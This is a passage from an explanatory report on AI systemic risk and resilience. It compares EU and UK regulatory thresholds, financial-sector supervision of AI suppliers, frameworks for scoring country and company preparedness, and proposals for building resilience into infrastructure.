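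The EU's Digital Services Act bases its strictest rules on a service's reach instead of its capability. They apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. At least once a year, these companies must assess risks from their services' design and use, including their recommendation algorithms. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and children. These duties, which first applied to platforms in 2023, don't depend on whether a platform uses advanced AI or has caused a disaster.

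The EU's Digital Services Act could cover a feed that makes millions of people slightly less willing to trust accurate news, but it does not cover a hospital's diagnostic software. Chatbots are harder to classify. In 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, and the European Commission began examining whether the law's strictest rules should apply to it.

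| | What brings a company under the rules | Could slowly accumulating harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Not as a catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | A model with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Yes, if it comes from those capabilities |
| EU Code of Practice | Signing the Code | Yes, but mostly at the developer's discretion |
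| EU Digital Services Act, strictest rules | A platform or search engine with 45 million monthly EU users | Yes, if it comes from that service |

### Broad definitions or narrow thresholds

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), Philipp Hacker, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Lilian Edwards argue that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act. The AI Act concentrates on the most advanced capabilities, so it may miss large-scale discrimination and systematic false statements by AI, both of which could damage institutions. They also warn that many AI agents could together cause a failure even if none was dangerous on its own. They want broader risk assessments, better coordination between the two laws, and explicit recognition of harms to groups.

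Their criticism of the definition seems right, because a model's capability is a poor guide to how much damage its failure would do. In the earlier example of a city with ten services, a shared failure would have been just as dangerous whether the model was simple or highly capable.

The best argument for narrow thresholds is that people can enforce them. A developer can count the operations used in training before it releases a model, and a court can count deaths after an accident. Measuring how far one product has weakened a country is much harder. Suppose 40 companies sell AI tools to hospitals, and the hospitals then take longer to recover from outages. To fine one company, a regulator would have to separate the effect of that company's tool from the effects of the other 39 and of staff shortages. If nobody can check whether companies are meeting a legal duty, the duty may mainly lead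 them to write long reports.

Broad definitions can also give officials too much power. A government with the power to punish harm to "public debate" could use it against lawful speech it dislikes.

A threshold based on computing power is clear, but it doesn't measure how much a society depends on a model. It also becomes a worse measure of capability as developers learn to train strong models with less computing power. A law could instead apply when, say, a quarter of a country's emergency departments rely on one model, which regulators could check as easily as a count of users. Regulators could also require suppliers to report how many essential services use each model, without first having to prove harm. Neither step would measure lost skills, but both would show where a failure affecting many services at once could do the most damage.

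### How financial regulators deal with shared suppliers

Financial regulators already watch for weaknesses in the financial system as a whole. In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board, which does this for the EU, published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* by Stephen Cecchetti and three co-authors. The paper links features of AI to familiar causes of financial crises. It covers the herding and fast-moving panics discussed earlier, and also warns that if a few companies supply most of the AI, banks may have no substitute when one of them fails.

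This is expert reasoning, not a measurement of how likely a crisis is. It is useful in practice because regulators already have tools for many of these problems. Cecchetti and his co-authors suggest adjusting the reserves that banks must hold and the automatic pauses in trading when prices fall too fast. They also want supervisors to have more staff and better technology.

British regulators come unusually close to measuring resilience directly. Banks and insurers must set an *impact tolerance* for each important service, the most disruption they consider tolerable. A bank might decide that customers can go without payments for at most 24 hours. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. If a bank repeated the same test every year and took longer each time to restore service, that would be good evidence of declining resilience,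 whether or not AI was the cause.

Britain also has rules for *critical third parties*, suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The rules can cover an AI company without defining AI, because the test is what would happen if the supplier failed. They took effect in January 2025, but they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated none. The committee also called for stress tests specific to AI. Britain has no separate AI law for finance, so regulators apply their general rules on matters such as customer protection and managers' responsibility.

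The EU moved faster, and in November 2025 its financial authorities named 19 critical technology suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The list did not include specialist AI developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. This omission may matter less than it seems, because many firms buy AI models through cloud companies. But supervisors who look only at the cloud company might miss that several cloud companies sell the same model.

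A 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found some evidence of concentration among suppliers. The three most frequently named AI model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, and the top three cloud suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud suppliers named. These percentages measure how often firms named a supplier, not how much work depended on it, so the supplier of a bank's marketing model counts as much as the supplier of the model that handles all its payments.

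Plans that would work individually can fail when many companies use them at the same time. Suppose ten banks each plan to switch to the second-largest AI supplier if the largest one fails. A supervisor who reviewed the plans separately could approve all ten, although the second supplier might not have enough computing power for all the banks at once. It would take a joint exercise to reveal the problem.

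This approach would be hard to copy in other parts of society. Banks have departments to answer regulators' questions, while a small clinic may have nobody who knows which AI models its software contains.

### Scoring a country

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework is a more general way to measure preparedness. Gandhi and colleagues first define what they want to know about a country, such as how well it could cope with a cyberattack, and then choose measurable indicators that should reflect it.

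Their trial on Australia shows that indicators can conflict. Australia was in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index, and 70% of its businesses reported taking preventive measures. But only 15% of government entities met required cybersecurity practices in 2024. About 30% of businesses with ten or more employees reported cyber incidents, compared with an average of about 20% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

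Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, because excellent preparation by banks won't help someone whose benefits office has stopped working. The higher rate of incidents might also partly reflect Australian firms' skill at noticing attacks. Gandhi and colleagues sensibly did not calculate a total score, and they discuss how hard it is to decide how much weight to give each indicator.

Some indicators are only loosely related to what they are meant to measure. The trial uses Australia's 1.8 million software developers on GitHub as a proxy for its supply of cybersecurity professionals, although most programmers are not security specialists. None of the trial's indicators measures whether people could keep an essential service going without AI. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that later versions could cover excessive reliance on AI and the loss of skills.

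### Scoring a company

In August 2026, Simons and colleagues extended the framework to companies that supply AI agents. They chose 16 indicators, mostly by grouping expert recommendations from the University of California, Berkeley. The recommendations barely covered how a company might make society more vulnerable, so the researchers added an indicator for how widely customers use the company's agents and in which critical settings.

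The indicator for error remediation illustrates the method.

1. **Definition.** The company should have procedures to reverse, repair or compensate for harm that its AI agents cause.
2. **Search.** Simons and colleagues looked for related keywords in 21 public Microsoft documents.
3. **Selection.** They read the matching passages and kept those that were really about the indicator. Error remediation had 15 matches, among the four highest totals.
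4. **Judgement.** They then asked whether the passages contained firm commitments and who would be responsible for keeping them.

The passages were weaker than one would expect from their number. One said that Microsoft applies "mitigations and remediation as appropriate". Others described sorting repairs by urgency after an incident, or helping people regain access to their accounts. Simons and colleagues concluded that "remediation" generally meant fixing a security problem rather than compensating people harmed by an AI agent.

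Suppose an AI agent mistakenly cancels 300 hospital appointments. Fixing the software prevents a repeat, but someone also has to restore the appointments, find the patients who need urgent care, and perhaps pay those who lost a day's wages. A company that only fixed the software could still get a high score if the score is based on how often it mentions remediation.

Simons and colleagues' method needs more checking. They report no discussion of rapid intervention in Microsoft's documents, yet their own table lists software that detects and stops risky actions by agents. They may have meant that Microsoft had not committed to emergency shutdowns, but another reader could easily score the same evidence differently. They recommend testing whether independent readers agree, and whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents.

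Without that second test, a high score might reflect only good public relations, and a low one might mean that a company keeps its procedures private. Even an accurate score would not show whether the company helps society, because, as Simons and colleagues point out, a tobacco company can manage its own risks very well.

### Building resilience into infrastructure

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) focus more on when to act than on how to measure the risk. In *Load-Bearing*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, they argue that power, transport and communications networks increasingly depend on AI, while AI depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. A failure could therefore spread in either direction, as in the earlier models of linked networks. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in.

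They mainly propose applying established resilience standards now, while companies are spending heavily on new systems. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting equipment to the internet, and say utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. This is a persuasive reason to act early. Manual valves cost little to include when engineers are still designing a water plant but are expensive to add once the plant is running.

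Early rules may not suit later technology, so acting too soon can lock in measures that don't work, but waiting can leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma matters less for measures that would help in almost any failure, such as manual controls, than for detailed rules about how an AI model must work.

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026) makes 18 recommendations to the US government, after four discussions with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity. The coalition wants resilience to be a central aim of AI security policy. It is an industry group that includes cybersecurity companies, which would probably benefit from more spending on security.

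US agencies and their allies have also issued guidance on using AI in the systems that control physical equipment. They advise operators to understand the risks, assess whether they need AI at all, govern the models properly and build in fail-safes, according to Utility Dive. Operators can ignore the guidance, so its effect depends on whether they see a reason to follow it.

### Resilience as a competitive advantage

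Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries and companies have a selfish reason to judge AI by its benefits minus the harm from its accidents. Jackson, who works at the RAND research institute, expects AI to make what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents" more common. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected, because nobody can foresee every way that failures might interact.

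He describes four possible futures, from one in which AI's benefits far exceed its costs to one in which the reverse is true. In the middle two, benefits and costs are nearly equal, and he shows that a country with 5% lower costs could overtake one that adopted advanced AI earlier.

As an invented example, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and accidents cause the leader 98 a year in harm, for a net gain of 2. A second country starts five years later but suffers 5% less harm, or 93.1, so it gains 6.9 a year. Its total gain passes the leader's about two years after it starts. If accidents caused the leader only 50 in harm, and the second country still suffered 5% less, it would gain 2.5 a year more than the leader and take 100 years to catch up.

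Resilience can therefore be a decisive advantage in the race when accidents cost almost as much as AI brings in, but it matters much less when they cost little. Jackson's example also leaves out the cost of resilience. He acknowledges elsewhere that maintaining manual equipment and training people to use it costs money every year. This expense could cancel a 5% saving.

Many of his suggestions are simple. A person who lets an AI agent manage their money could keep some in an account the agent can't access. A company could limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake produces a few unwanted parts instead of thousands. Infrastructure operators should keep ways to operate without AI, even if these are less efficient. Data centres should be able to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off everyone else's.

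Bengio and colleagues say that each organisation tends to invest too little in resilience because the benefits spread across society, while Jackson stresses the benefits that an organisation keeps for itself. Both can be right about different measures. A bank gains directly from a backup that keeps its own payments running but gains little from training retired nurses to help in an emergency, so competition will probably encourage the first kind of investment much more than the second. Jackson also recognises that a company may not protect itself if it expects a careless neighbour's failure to spread to it anyway.

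### How well the remedies work

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence about how well resilience measures work against AI risks, and say that many are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that such measures can reduce vulnerability and improve recovery. That is a good reason to try them for AI, but AI failures may be harder to notice than a disaster such as a flood. A hospital, for example, may not know for weeks that its software has been giving bad advice.

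Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 409 people in 57 countries that found wide regional differences in how prepared respondents thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. These are opinions, so a country whose respondents were confident could still be badly prepared.

Funding is hard to compare too. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that also covers other causes, so the amount for resilience may be far smaller.

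Some remedies could also weaken as people rely more on AI. Bengio and colleagues cite human involvement in AI decisions as one measure that keeps vital services going when AI fails. It works only if the people involved can still do the job without AI. A hospital could require a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis, and its doctors could follow that rule for ten years but still become unable to work without the software.
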